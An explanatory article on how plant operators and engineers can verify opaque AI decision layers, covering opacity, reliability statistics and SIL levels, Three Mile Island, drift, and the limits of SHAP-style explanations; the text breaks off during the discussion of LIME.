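# Can Operators Verify an AI Decision Layer They Cannot Inspect?

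## What is an AI decision layer, and why can its users not see inside it?

An AI decision layer is software that uses a model fitted to data to turn sensor readings into a judgement, a recommendation or a control action. Refineries, chemical plants and power grids place this software between their instruments and the people responsible for safety. Operators run the process and act on the layer's output. Engineers on the same site select, install, test and maintain the layer and answer for its safety, although someone else, usually a vendor, built the model. Neither group can normally follow the steps from the readings to the output, a condition known as opacity, but both still have to decide whether to rely on that output.

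A conventional controller opens a valve when a tank level passes a threshold that an engineer chose, and anyone with the documentation can look up that threshold. A learned model's rule comes from training rather than from an engineer. The training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit past examples or score well in a simulation.

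### From sensor to shutdown

One example is a monitor on a gas compressor, the machine that raises the pressure of gas so that it flows down a pipeline. The monitor reads vibration, the temperature of the bearings that carry the shaft, and the discharge pressure, which is the pressure of the gas as it leaves. Its screen shows only "run" or "shut down".

A probe near the bearing produces a voltage that varies with the shaft's movement. Electronics sample that voltage thousands of times a second, and software condenses the samples into a few features, such as the strength of the vibration at the shaft's rotation speed. The model multiplies the features by its weights, adds up the products, and repeats this through several stages to produce one score. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means the readings resemble those that came before past failures. A line of code then compares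 the score with a threshold, say 0.8, and puts one of the two words on the screen.

Converting a score into a decision discards a lot of information. Scores of 0.79 and 0.02 both appear as "run", though an operator would want to know which one the machine received. People choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more failing machines but also stops healthy ones more often.

An operator may read "shut down" on the screen and press the stop button, or the layer may send the stop command itself. The operator has at least a chance to doubt a wrong output before it takes effect, but if the layer sends the command, any protection against that output has to be in place beforehand.

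Engineers describe where equipment sits in a plant with the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery to the business offices. Level 0 holds the sensors and the devices that move things, level 1 the local controllers, level 2 the control-room systems for one process or line, and level 3 the systems that supervise a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 hold the business networks. A table in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at most of these levels. Some level 1 controllers already run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or hold a machine in a known safe state. At level 2, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. At level 3, they predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Large language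 models are mostly used at the business levels, on data exported from the plant.

The compressor monitor could sit on any of levels 1 to 3, and its level affects what a user can check. Inside a local controller, it works on fresh readings. On level 3, it may work from the site's archive, where other software has already averaged the readings and perhaps smoothed out a short spike that mattered.

### Layers at work in 2025 and 2026

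TotalEnergies has been piloting an AI decision layer that advises operators at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Honeywell (2025), the supplier, announced the pilot and presented the product, Experion Operations Assistant, as a way for operators to make faster, better-informed decisions. The assistant monitors the delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest residue of crude oil until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. According to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, it forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, which gave operators time to act. An engineer could not calculate an error rate from these five forecasts without also knowing the number of false warnings and the number of events the assistant missed.

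An AI decision layer at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan acts by itself. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company and its supplier, Yokogawa, handed the valves to a model. They trained it on a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and keeps those that score well. Engineers then reviewed the model's behaviour and sent it back for more training when they found it hard to explain. Before the model got direct control, operators spent six months reading its recommendations and typing in the settings they accepted. In early 2022 it ran for 35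 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product, and it has now been in routine use for more than four years. Over the first year it cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control.

These results deserve some caution because they come from an ENEOS manager speaking at Yokogawa's conference, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, but the engineering arrangement is still informative. The manager said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed limits constrain the model, the plant's older alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active, and operators can switch the model off.

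Yokogawa has since gone further at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several cooperating AI agents control the removal of acid gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes another gradual introduction, in three phases, with training on a simulator and a connection to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions still apply. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reported 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity. These figures measure efficiency, and a controller that achieves them could still do the wrong thing in a rare upset.

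Operators increasingly let AI decision layers act directly. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) described plants and grids moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, while pressure from boards and investors shortens testing. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial sites, and so has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. But the deployments in Japan and Saudi Arabia support the observation that AI is moving into the control loop.

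### What a contract can open, and what it cannot

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, when a company withholds its design to protect its business. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistics. The third is that learned models work by adjusting very many numbers at once, not by following steps that match human reasoning. Burrell gives the example of a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Someone who inspects its inner weights does not find the loops and strokes that a person would look for.

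The distinction matters to a plant because the remedies differ. A contract can do much to reduce secrecy, since it can require disclosure of information that somebody already has. CISA advises buyers to require explicit details of a product's AI features, a list of its software components, and notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice. The compressor's engineer might also ask which machines supplied the training data, what the threshold is, and whether the screen could show the score.

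Training addresses lack of expertise. An operator can learn what a score is and why a model becomes less accurate when the process changes. The same guidance recommends teaching staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. This training helps operators judge an output better, but it doesn't help them follow how the model produced it.

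Neither disclosure nor expertise does much to make a learned model less opaque. Even if the vendor hands over everything and the engineer has a doctorate in machine learning, she will open the file of weights and find perhaps 50,000 numbers. She can repeat any of the multiplications and still be unable to explain why this morning's vibration pattern scored 0.3. A buyer can avoid this difficulty by specifying a simpler model at the start, such as a short list of rules, and accepting any loss of accuracy. A plant that chooses a large learned model takes on the difficulty. Methods that generate explanations are meant to reduce it, but whether those explanations match what the model computed is a separate question.

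Philosophers of science met the same difficulty in computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for knowing whether the result is right. A process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being that person is. Opacity is therefore relative to a person. The compressor monitor may be opaque to the operator in ways it is not to the vendor, and essentially opaque to both.

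Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that "relevant elements" is too vague a term to base the definition on. If a calculation is divided into a few large pieces, a scientist can know them all, and nothing looks opaque. If it is divided into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. In the compressor example, the engineer can easily know that three readings go in and a score comes out, and has no use for the details of the 31,407th multiplication. The engineer lacks an explanation, at a level between these two, of why these readings lead to "run". Beisbart's own proposal fits this case better, because it defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Defining opacity by degree also lets an engineer choosing between two products ask which is less opaque.

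Humphreys also raised the old question of whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. Most people who trust a thermometer could not explain how it works. Operators and engineers might likewise be able to verify a layer without seeing inside it, but "verify" covers two different tasks.

### One output, or the whole system

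*Output verification* means checking whether a single output is right. For example, an operator may need to know whether "run" is correct when the compressor sounds rough. *System verification* means establishing that the layer will be right often enough across the conditions it will meet, such as winter, a different gas mixture, a bearing change, or a sensor that has begun to drift.

Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. If the compressor is healthy for 999 hours in every 1,000, a broken monitor that always displays "run" will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. An operator who checked a few of its outputs on ordinary nights would find them all correct.

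What people can check depends on their role. The operator has the word on the screen, the other instruments, a colleague who can walk out to the machine, and perhaps a few minutes. The engineer has months of logged outputs and maintenance records showing which bearings failed, and can replay old recordings through the layer to compare its answers with what happened. The vendor has the weights and the training data, but may know little about this compressor or the gas that has flowed through it since spring. A regulator has documents, test reports and, after an accident, whatever the site recorded, which may be very little. According to Lee, too many industrial organisations cannot determine what happened in an incident, or when or why, because they never collected the data.

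Safety engineering has terms for specifying how often a protection must work. A *safety function* is an action that brings a plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. A *safe state* is one in which the hazard can do no harm. For the compressor, that might mean stopped, cut off from the pipeline and vented. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the safety function fails when it is needed. If a dangerous condition arises once in ten years and this probability is 0.01, the condition will go unanswered about once in a thousand years.

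For ordinary hardware, engineers can estimate the probability of failure on demand from failure rates. Suppose a shutdown valve seizes unnoticed once in 50 years on average, and the plant tests it every year. A seizure then stays hidden for about half a year, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time (1/50 × 1/2 = 0.01). Now suppose the AI monitor triggers the shutdown and misses one real failure in twenty. The shutdown fails if either the monitor or the valve fails, so its probability of failure on demand rises to about 0.06, mostly because of the monitor.

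The figure for the model is also much harder to obtain. A yearly test catches a valve that has seized at some unpredictable moment. But a fixed model will usually return the same wrong answer every time it receives the same readings, and a test with familiar readings will never expose the fault.

### Three Mile Island

Long before control rooms used machine learning, operators had to judge an indicator they could not simply trust. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. But shutdown alone does not make a reactor safe, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of the earlier output, and water has to carry it away.

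Pressure had risen when the pumps stopped, and a relief valve had opened to release it, as it should. The valve should have closed again thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. The light correctly showed that the valve had been commanded to close, but nothing on that circuit measured the valve's position.

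Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The temperature in the drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F (about 140°C), and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. Pressure in the cooling system kept falling. But the operators could attribute the hot drain pipe to a small leak that had kept it hot for some time, and to the valve having just opened. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones.

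One reading misled the operators. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a short history by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. Staff inferred this from the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into that tank, so its level rose while the core was losing coolant. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted. According to the NRC, the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on health.

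Output verification was possible that morning because the crew could read the drain-pipe temperature, which did not depend on the circuit behind the light. They discounted the reading because it had been slightly high for months and because their training had not prepared them for this kind of accident. The light was opaque only because information was missing, and an engineer with the wiring diagram could have worked out in a few minutes that it showed the command. No such diagram would explain why the compressor monitor's screen shows "run".

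## How much can testing from the outside prove?

An engineer who doesn't understand why the compressor monitor shows "run" can still feed it readings and count its mistakes. Software engineers call this black-box testing, and it needs no access to the weights. It works well for modest claims about reliability. Stronger claims need many more trials, and a short calculation gives the number.

Suppose the monitor fails on a fraction p of the dangerous conditions it meets, and each condition in the test is an independent draw from those the compressor will really face. The monitor handles one condition correctly with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer wants to claim that p is below 1 in 1,000. If the claim is false, the monitor gets through n conditions without a failure with a probability of at most 0.999ⁿ. She chooses n so that this probability falls to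 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. After 2,995 demands without a failure, an operator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor's probability of failure per demand is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Here, 95 per cent confidence means only that a monitor worse than the claim would pass this test at most one time in twenty. For a small claimed probability p, the number of failure-free demands needed at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by p.

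If a layer controls a process continuously, its failure rate is measured per hour instead of per demand. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10 million hours takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years.

Software can have a failure probability even though a fixed model always returns the same answer to the same readings. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, attribute the randomness to the software's surroundings. The program is right or wrong on each input, but nobody can predict when the plant will produce an input that it gets wrong. The formula therefore holds only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as the plant's inputs.

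### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level covers a tenfold range, measured as the probability of failure on demand for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and as dangerous failures per hour for those that act often or continuously.

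| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
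| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

These counts follow *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) and are just enough to place a function in its band with 95 per cent confidence. An annex to the standard, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), uses the strict end of each band, so its counts are ten times as high, for example 30,000 demands for SIL 3. A vendor who says that operating history supports "SIL 3" could mean either figure.

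The levels apply to the whole safety function, including the valve. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 sets no such number for software alone, because it treats software faults as systematic rather than random. But a function cannot be more reliable than the software it depends on, so Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the software inherits a reliability requirement anyway. The compressor shutdown described earlier, with a monitor that missed one failure in twenty, had a probability of failure on demand of about 0.06, which limits it to SIL 1 no matter how good the valve is.

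If the compressor meets a dangerous condition once in ten years, collecting 2,995 demands will take about 30,000 years. A vendor with 1,000 identical machines in similar service could collect them in about 30 years, and could collect the 30 demands needed for SIL 1 in about four months. Waiting for real events can therefore support a weak claim about a widely sold product, but it takes far too long to support a strong claim about one machine.

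### The case against proving very high reliability

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a target for aircraft of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until the first failure would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

Testing would still take far too long if testers repaired each bug as it appeared and projected the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli made this projection using data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

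Their expected test times are shorter for slow systems. If a program receives one input an hour and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target drops to about 32 years. At one input a day, it drops to 16 months. A compressor monitor that gives a verdict once an hour is slow in this sense. But the tester also has to decide whether each answer is right, which may require someone to open a bearing. Butler and Finelli warned that checking answers often takes longer than running the program.

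Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. For an observer with no initial opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

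Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, which is little assurance for a plant intended to run for decades. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in that level of reliability before the test begins.

They then asked what could justify such a belief, and found the usual justifications weak. If a development method has produced a good system in ten projects out of ten, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the eleventh will also be good is 11/12. That is far from certainty that it will meet a very demanding target. They also reported that British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow safety software to be credited with a probability of failure on demand lower than 1 in 10,000. Plant designers could work within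 that limit by adding separate protections, so that no single program had to be extraordinarily reliable.

Both papers concern very high reliability targets. An AI decision layer may need to succeed only nine times in ten if it advises operators and the older alarms and shutdowns still work as a backup. A run of 29 demands without a failure supports that claim. The papers' arguments matter most when a plant removes the older protections because the new layer seems to be doing well.

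### Adding what the engineer already knows

The formula for n ignores everything the engineer knew before the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, put some of that knowledge back with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is no higher than ε". Many distributions of belief fit that statement, and the method picks the one least favourable to the system. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p is then at least

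θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence, here 0.9, and p is larger than ε.

Suppose the compressor's engineer wants 95 per cent confidence that the monitor fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and the vendor designed it to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000. She needs 830 failure-free demands if she is already 90 per cent confident that the design goal was met, but 5,710 if she is only 10 per cent confident, nearly twice the 2,995 from the simple formula. Zhao and colleagues found that prior confidence has the same effect on how much testing self-driving cars need. Showing that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a fatality under the classical method. Under their method, it takes 69 million with a strong prior and 476 million with a weak one.

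Much therefore depends on the prior, and a justified prior is hard to get for a learned model. Engineers gain early confidence in conventional software partly by checking its design, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet do this properly for machine learning. They rely instead on simple safety components around the model, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. For learned monitors on gas compressors, there may be only a handful of such systems.

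More recent work shows that a convenient assumption can greatly reduce the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered an assessor who wants 99 per cent confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. If she initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. If she keeps only a few features of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest, she needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which ones she keeps.

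All these calculations treat trials as independent, with the same chance of failure each time. Daniels and Tudor argue that most software breaks this condition because it carries information over from one run to the next. They describe a counter that works 65,535 times and then overflows, so it is certain to fail after a long perfect record. A program that mishandles 29 February could start in March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours without an error, then fail the next day. They also object to pooling running time across copies, because a million hours from copies that each ran for one hour doesn't show that any copy can run for two.

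Ladkin and Littlewood defend the statistics, but the conditions they set are almost as discouraging. The record must include every failure that occurred, and future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones. Even the developer may not know what the software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

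The compressor's engineer should therefore be wary of a vendor's total of fleet hours. Hours on machines with different gas, bearings or sensors come from a different mix of inputs. They could reasonably raise her prior a little, but she can't enter them in the formula as though her own machine had run them.

### The errors that nobody investigates

Suppose the monitor makes 100,000 checks, and the compressor is in danger during 100 of them. The monitor detects 99 per cent of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the checks made when the compressor is safe, which are rates that look good on a data sheet.

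| | Screen shows "shut down" | Screen shows "run" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy machine | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or about one in 21. Hazards are so rare that even a small error rate on the healthy checks produces far more alarms than the hazards do. CISA therefore advises operators to compare the false alarms they expect with the base rate of real events. This monitor's accuracy is 98.0 per cent, lower than the 99.9 per cent of the broken monitor that always displays "run".

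When an alarm sounds, an operator looks at the other instruments and a technician inspects the machine, so within a few months the crew has a good idea of the rate of false alarms, which cost money. Nobody inspects the machine when the monitor outputs "run", so the crew does not learn the rate of misses, which can kill people. The single miss is among 97,903 outputs that look exactly like it, and an engineer who had 1,000 of them checked at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

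A miss is sometimes discovered when the bearing fails. But a technician may replace the bearing at the next planned overhaul without noticing how close it was to failing, or an operator may slow the machine for some other reason and unknowingly prevent the failure. The log then contains a wrong "run" decision that looks correct. This violates the condition that every failure comes to light and makes the monitor's record look better than it was.

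To show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the engineer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

real hazards in a row without a miss. If she allows one miss, she needs 473. The monitor in the table caught 99 out of 100, and that result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true miss rate of almost 5 per cent. Another 100,000 quiet hours would tighten her estimate of the false-alarm rate, but they would add nothing to her estimate of the miss rate.

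### Seeded faults and simulators

Since real hazards are scarce, the engineer can create some, called seeded faults. A technician might fix a small weight to the shaft to unbalance it, loosen a sensor, or play a recorded failure into the electronics in place of the live signal. The engineer knows the right answer beforehand, so she doesn't need to open a bearing to check the software's answer. If the software accepts recordings and takes a tenth of a second on each, it can process 2,995 in five minutes.

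*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that it may be feasible to test the complete system enough if engineers can automate the tests or have a realistic simulation in which they place high confidence. That confidence is hard to earn. Playing one recording 299 times amounts to a single trial. Adding a little random noise to make 299 versions helps less than it appears to, because they all still come from the same bearing failing in the same way.

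Engineers can also seed only the faults that someone has thought of. Suppose the engineer assembles 299 distinct faults and the monitor catches every one, but one real hazard in ten is of a kind missing from her collection. The monitor could miss all of those hazards, which would make its true miss rate about 10 per cent, even though the test seemed to show a rate of less than 1 per cent.

A simulator can produce conditions that would be too dangerous to create on a live machine, and it can combine them, such as a cold start with a worn bearing and a change of gas. But its equations leave things out. If the vendor trained the layer on the same simulator, as vendors may with reinforcement learning, the layer could have adapted to those omissions, so a good score there is weak evidence of how it will perform in the plant. A simulator from a different supplier, or one that the engineer has checked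 against recordings of real upsets, is a better test.

Seeded faults are most useful for finding failures. One missed seeded fault is solid evidence of a weakness, however often that kind of fault occurs in service. A long run of caught faults supports an estimate of the detection rate only to the extent that the seeded faults resemble real ones in kind and proportion.

### Testing on the site

CISA recommends testing the layer in stages, first on equipment built for tests, then in a more realistic setting that may include real controllers, and in the working plant only after it has done well enough elsewhere.

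At handover, the engineer and the vendor usually run a *site acceptance test*, a scripted series of checks on the installed system. It is good at catching installation errors, such as swapped temperature channels, a pressure in the wrong units or a clock an hour behind the control room's, but it is too short to establish a failure rate. If the monitor detects all 20 hazard scenarios in a script, the result supports a miss rate below about 14 per cent.

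The engineer can run a stricter test with recordings from her own site that the vendor has never seen. Suppose her archive covers the run-up to 12 bearing failures. If she withholds these from training, she can measure how well the model detects failures on her machines that it has not been trained on, whereas a test on recordings used in training would partly measure memorization. She should withhold every reading from a given failure, because readings taken a minute apart from the same bearing are nearly identical, and a random split would put some in the training set and some in the test set. She should also keep the results from the vendor until the end, because each adjustment made in response to them makes the test recordings a little more like training data. Even then, with so few failures to test on, detecting all 12 supports only a miss rate below 22 per cent.

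In *shadow operation*, the layer receives live signals and logs what it would have displayed, while the existing protection stays in charge and the operators do not see the output. This tests the layer on the plant's real mix of inputs, including the dirty and missing readings that vendors tend to remove from their test sets. The engineer can also compare the log with what happened when no one acted on the layer's warnings. If operators stop the compressor because of a warning, they may never learn whether it would have failed.

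ENEOS used a related arrangement in the six months before its model took direct control. By the zero-failure formula, six months without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than once every two months. The 35-day run that followed supports a claim that it needs a manual takeover less than once every 12 days. The trial gave good evidence that the model could handle ordinary operation, but little evidence about how it would handle rare upsets.

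An engineer can make a shadow trial more informative by choosing which "run" outputs to investigate, since a random sample will almost certainly contain only healthy machines. If the vendor's software shows the score, she can send a technician with a separate vibration meter whenever it falls just under the threshold, say between 0.6 and 0.8, where misses are more likely. She would still miss hazards that the model scores at 0.02. Testing for such blind spots inside the model requires access to its weights, which the site may not have.

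### Drift, plant changes and updates

A test record covers one version of the software in one set of conditions, and both change. *Drift* is a loss of accuracy that occurs when a model receives data unlike its training data. CISA's December 2025 guidance lists drift among the known risks of AI in industrial plants and adds that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. The guidance gives no figures for how much accuracy industrial models lose or how fast, so engineers have to track the loss at their own sites.

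On the compressor, the causes can be mundane. The pipeline may start to carry a heavier gas, a contractor may fit bearings from another manufacturer, or a replacement probe may read 10 per cent low. None of these changes is a fault, and nobody may think to mention them to the person responsible for the AI. But the low-reading probe could lower every score the model produces, so that fewer healthy checks and fewer real hazards cross the threshold of 0.8. The control room crew would notice only that there were fewer false alarms, and might well conclude that the monitor had improved.

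The engineer can watch for this without inspecting the model. Each week, she can compare the distribution of inputs and scores with the distribution from the shadow trial. She can investigate a fall in alarms as seriously as a rise, and replay a fixed set of seeded faults through the physical sensors after any maintenance. CISA recommends similar monitoring, with statistical limits on the outputs and thresholds at which the plant goes back to a system without AI.

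Updates cause a different problem. Daniels and Tudor insist that a reliability claim holds only for the tested version on the tested hardware, and that testers must start again after a change unless they can justify keeping the earlier data. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse the program becomes. The only way they could see to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that fix. This is also a serious concern for a learned model, since retraining can change many weights at once and alter answers unrelated to the original complaint.

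If the vendor updates the monitor every three months, no version runs for more than about 2,190 hours. The best claim its operating record can support is then less than one failure a month, even if the product has run perfectly for ten years. The engineer can carry over some confidence from earlier versions as a prior, but she needs a reason to think the new version resembles them in the ways that matter.

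CISA also advises plants to keep refining their models with new data, which is a sensible way to correct drift, but each refinement creates a new version with no track record. An engineer can reduce this problem by adding terms to the contract: no update without notice, a right to postpone it, and a period in which the new version runs in shadow beside the old one. She can also replay her withheld recordings through each new version. The replay takes minutes and will show whether the monitor now gets something wrong that it used to get right, but only for the 12 failures she recorded.

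## Do explanation displays report how the model reached its output?

Testing from outside can measure how often a monitor is wrong, but the operator still sees only one word on a screen. Vendors can add an *explanation interface*, a display that gives reasons for an output. On the compressor monitor, it might be a bar chart showing how much each sensor added to the score, or a sentence such as "shut down because the bearing is hot and vibrating". *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still sound right, because an operator who already suspects the bearing will find any mention of it convincing.

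Most explanation displays get their reasons from a second program that runs after the model has computed its score. That program has to reduce thousands of multiplications to a few numbers or sentences, and each method of doing so discards different information.

### Dividing the score among the sensors

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular version based on a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

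SHAP needs a baseline for comparison, such as the readings of a healthy compressor. The software starts with every sensor at its baseline value, switches the sensors one at a time to their current readings, and records how much the score changes at each switch. The size of the change can depend on which sensors the software has already switched, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For sensor i out of M sensors, the result is

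φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other sensors, and |S| is the number of sensors in S. f(S) is the score when the sensors in S have their current readings and the rest stay at the baseline. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the sensors in which exactly the sensors in S come before sensor i.

The shares always add up to the difference between the current score and the baseline score. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division also gives a missing input no share and never lowers a sensor's share when a change to the model makes that sensor count for more. These conditions make the division fair, but they don't guarantee that anyone can work out the model's rule from it.

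With 20 sensors, the full formula needs scores for about a million combinations of sensors, so software usually scores only a sample of them. It also often treats the sensors as independent, so the model may receive combinations of readings the compressor never produces, such as the vibration of a machine at full speed with the discharge pressure of a stopped one.

### Three rules that produce the same bars

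A monitor with two on/off inputs can show what SHAP leaves out. One input is whether the bearing is hot, and the other is whether the shaft is vibrating. Three models score these inputs differently. The first gives a score of 1 only when both conditions hold. The second adds 0.5 for each condition, and the third gives a score of 1 when at least one holds. The baseline is a machine with neither condition, which all three models score at 0.

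| Rule | Hot only | Vibrating only | Both | SHAP shares when both hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Under all three rules, each condition's contribution averages 0.5 across the two possible orders. Under the "both needed" rule, the first condition adds 0 and the second adds 1. Under the additive rule, each adds 0.5 in either order. Under the "either is enough" rule, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0.

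Two equal bars beside "shut down" are correct by SHAP's definition for all three models, so an operator who sees them can't tell which model is running. If only the bearing is hot the following week, the three models will score 0, 0.5 and 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the third stops the compressor and the other two leave it running.

A different baseline hardly helps. If the vendor uses the average of past data, and each condition occurs independently 1 per cent of the time, the bars change to 0.500, 0.495 and 0.490.

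A bar of zero can also mislead. For example, high discharge pressure might raise the score by 0.5 when the bearing is cool and lower it by 0.5 when the bearing is hot. When both readings are high, the two effects average to zero, so the display shows no bar for pressure, even though returning the pressure to normal would raise the score by 0.5.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose shares add up as SHAP's do and which, when a model just sums a separate contribution from each reading, bases each reading's share on its own contribution alone. Someone who sees only the shares cannot count on doing better than random guessing about whether raising a reading would raise or lower the output. The theorem assumes a flexible model, such as a neural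 network, and readings that take more than a few values, so it applies to the kind of monitor a plant would buy but not to the two on/off sensors.

Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model many times can answer such questions better than complex attribution methods. With two on/off sensors, the engineer needs only four runs to fill in the table. With real sensors, she could rerun the model on data from a recorded shutdown, lowering the bearing temperature five degrees at a time to see where the score drops.

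### Simple fits, smallest changes and past cases

LIME, another popular method, also runs the model repeatedly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to approximate a complex model with a simple one near a single case. The software makes many altered copies of the input and scores each one with the model. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to those scores, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The display shows the weights in that sum as bars.

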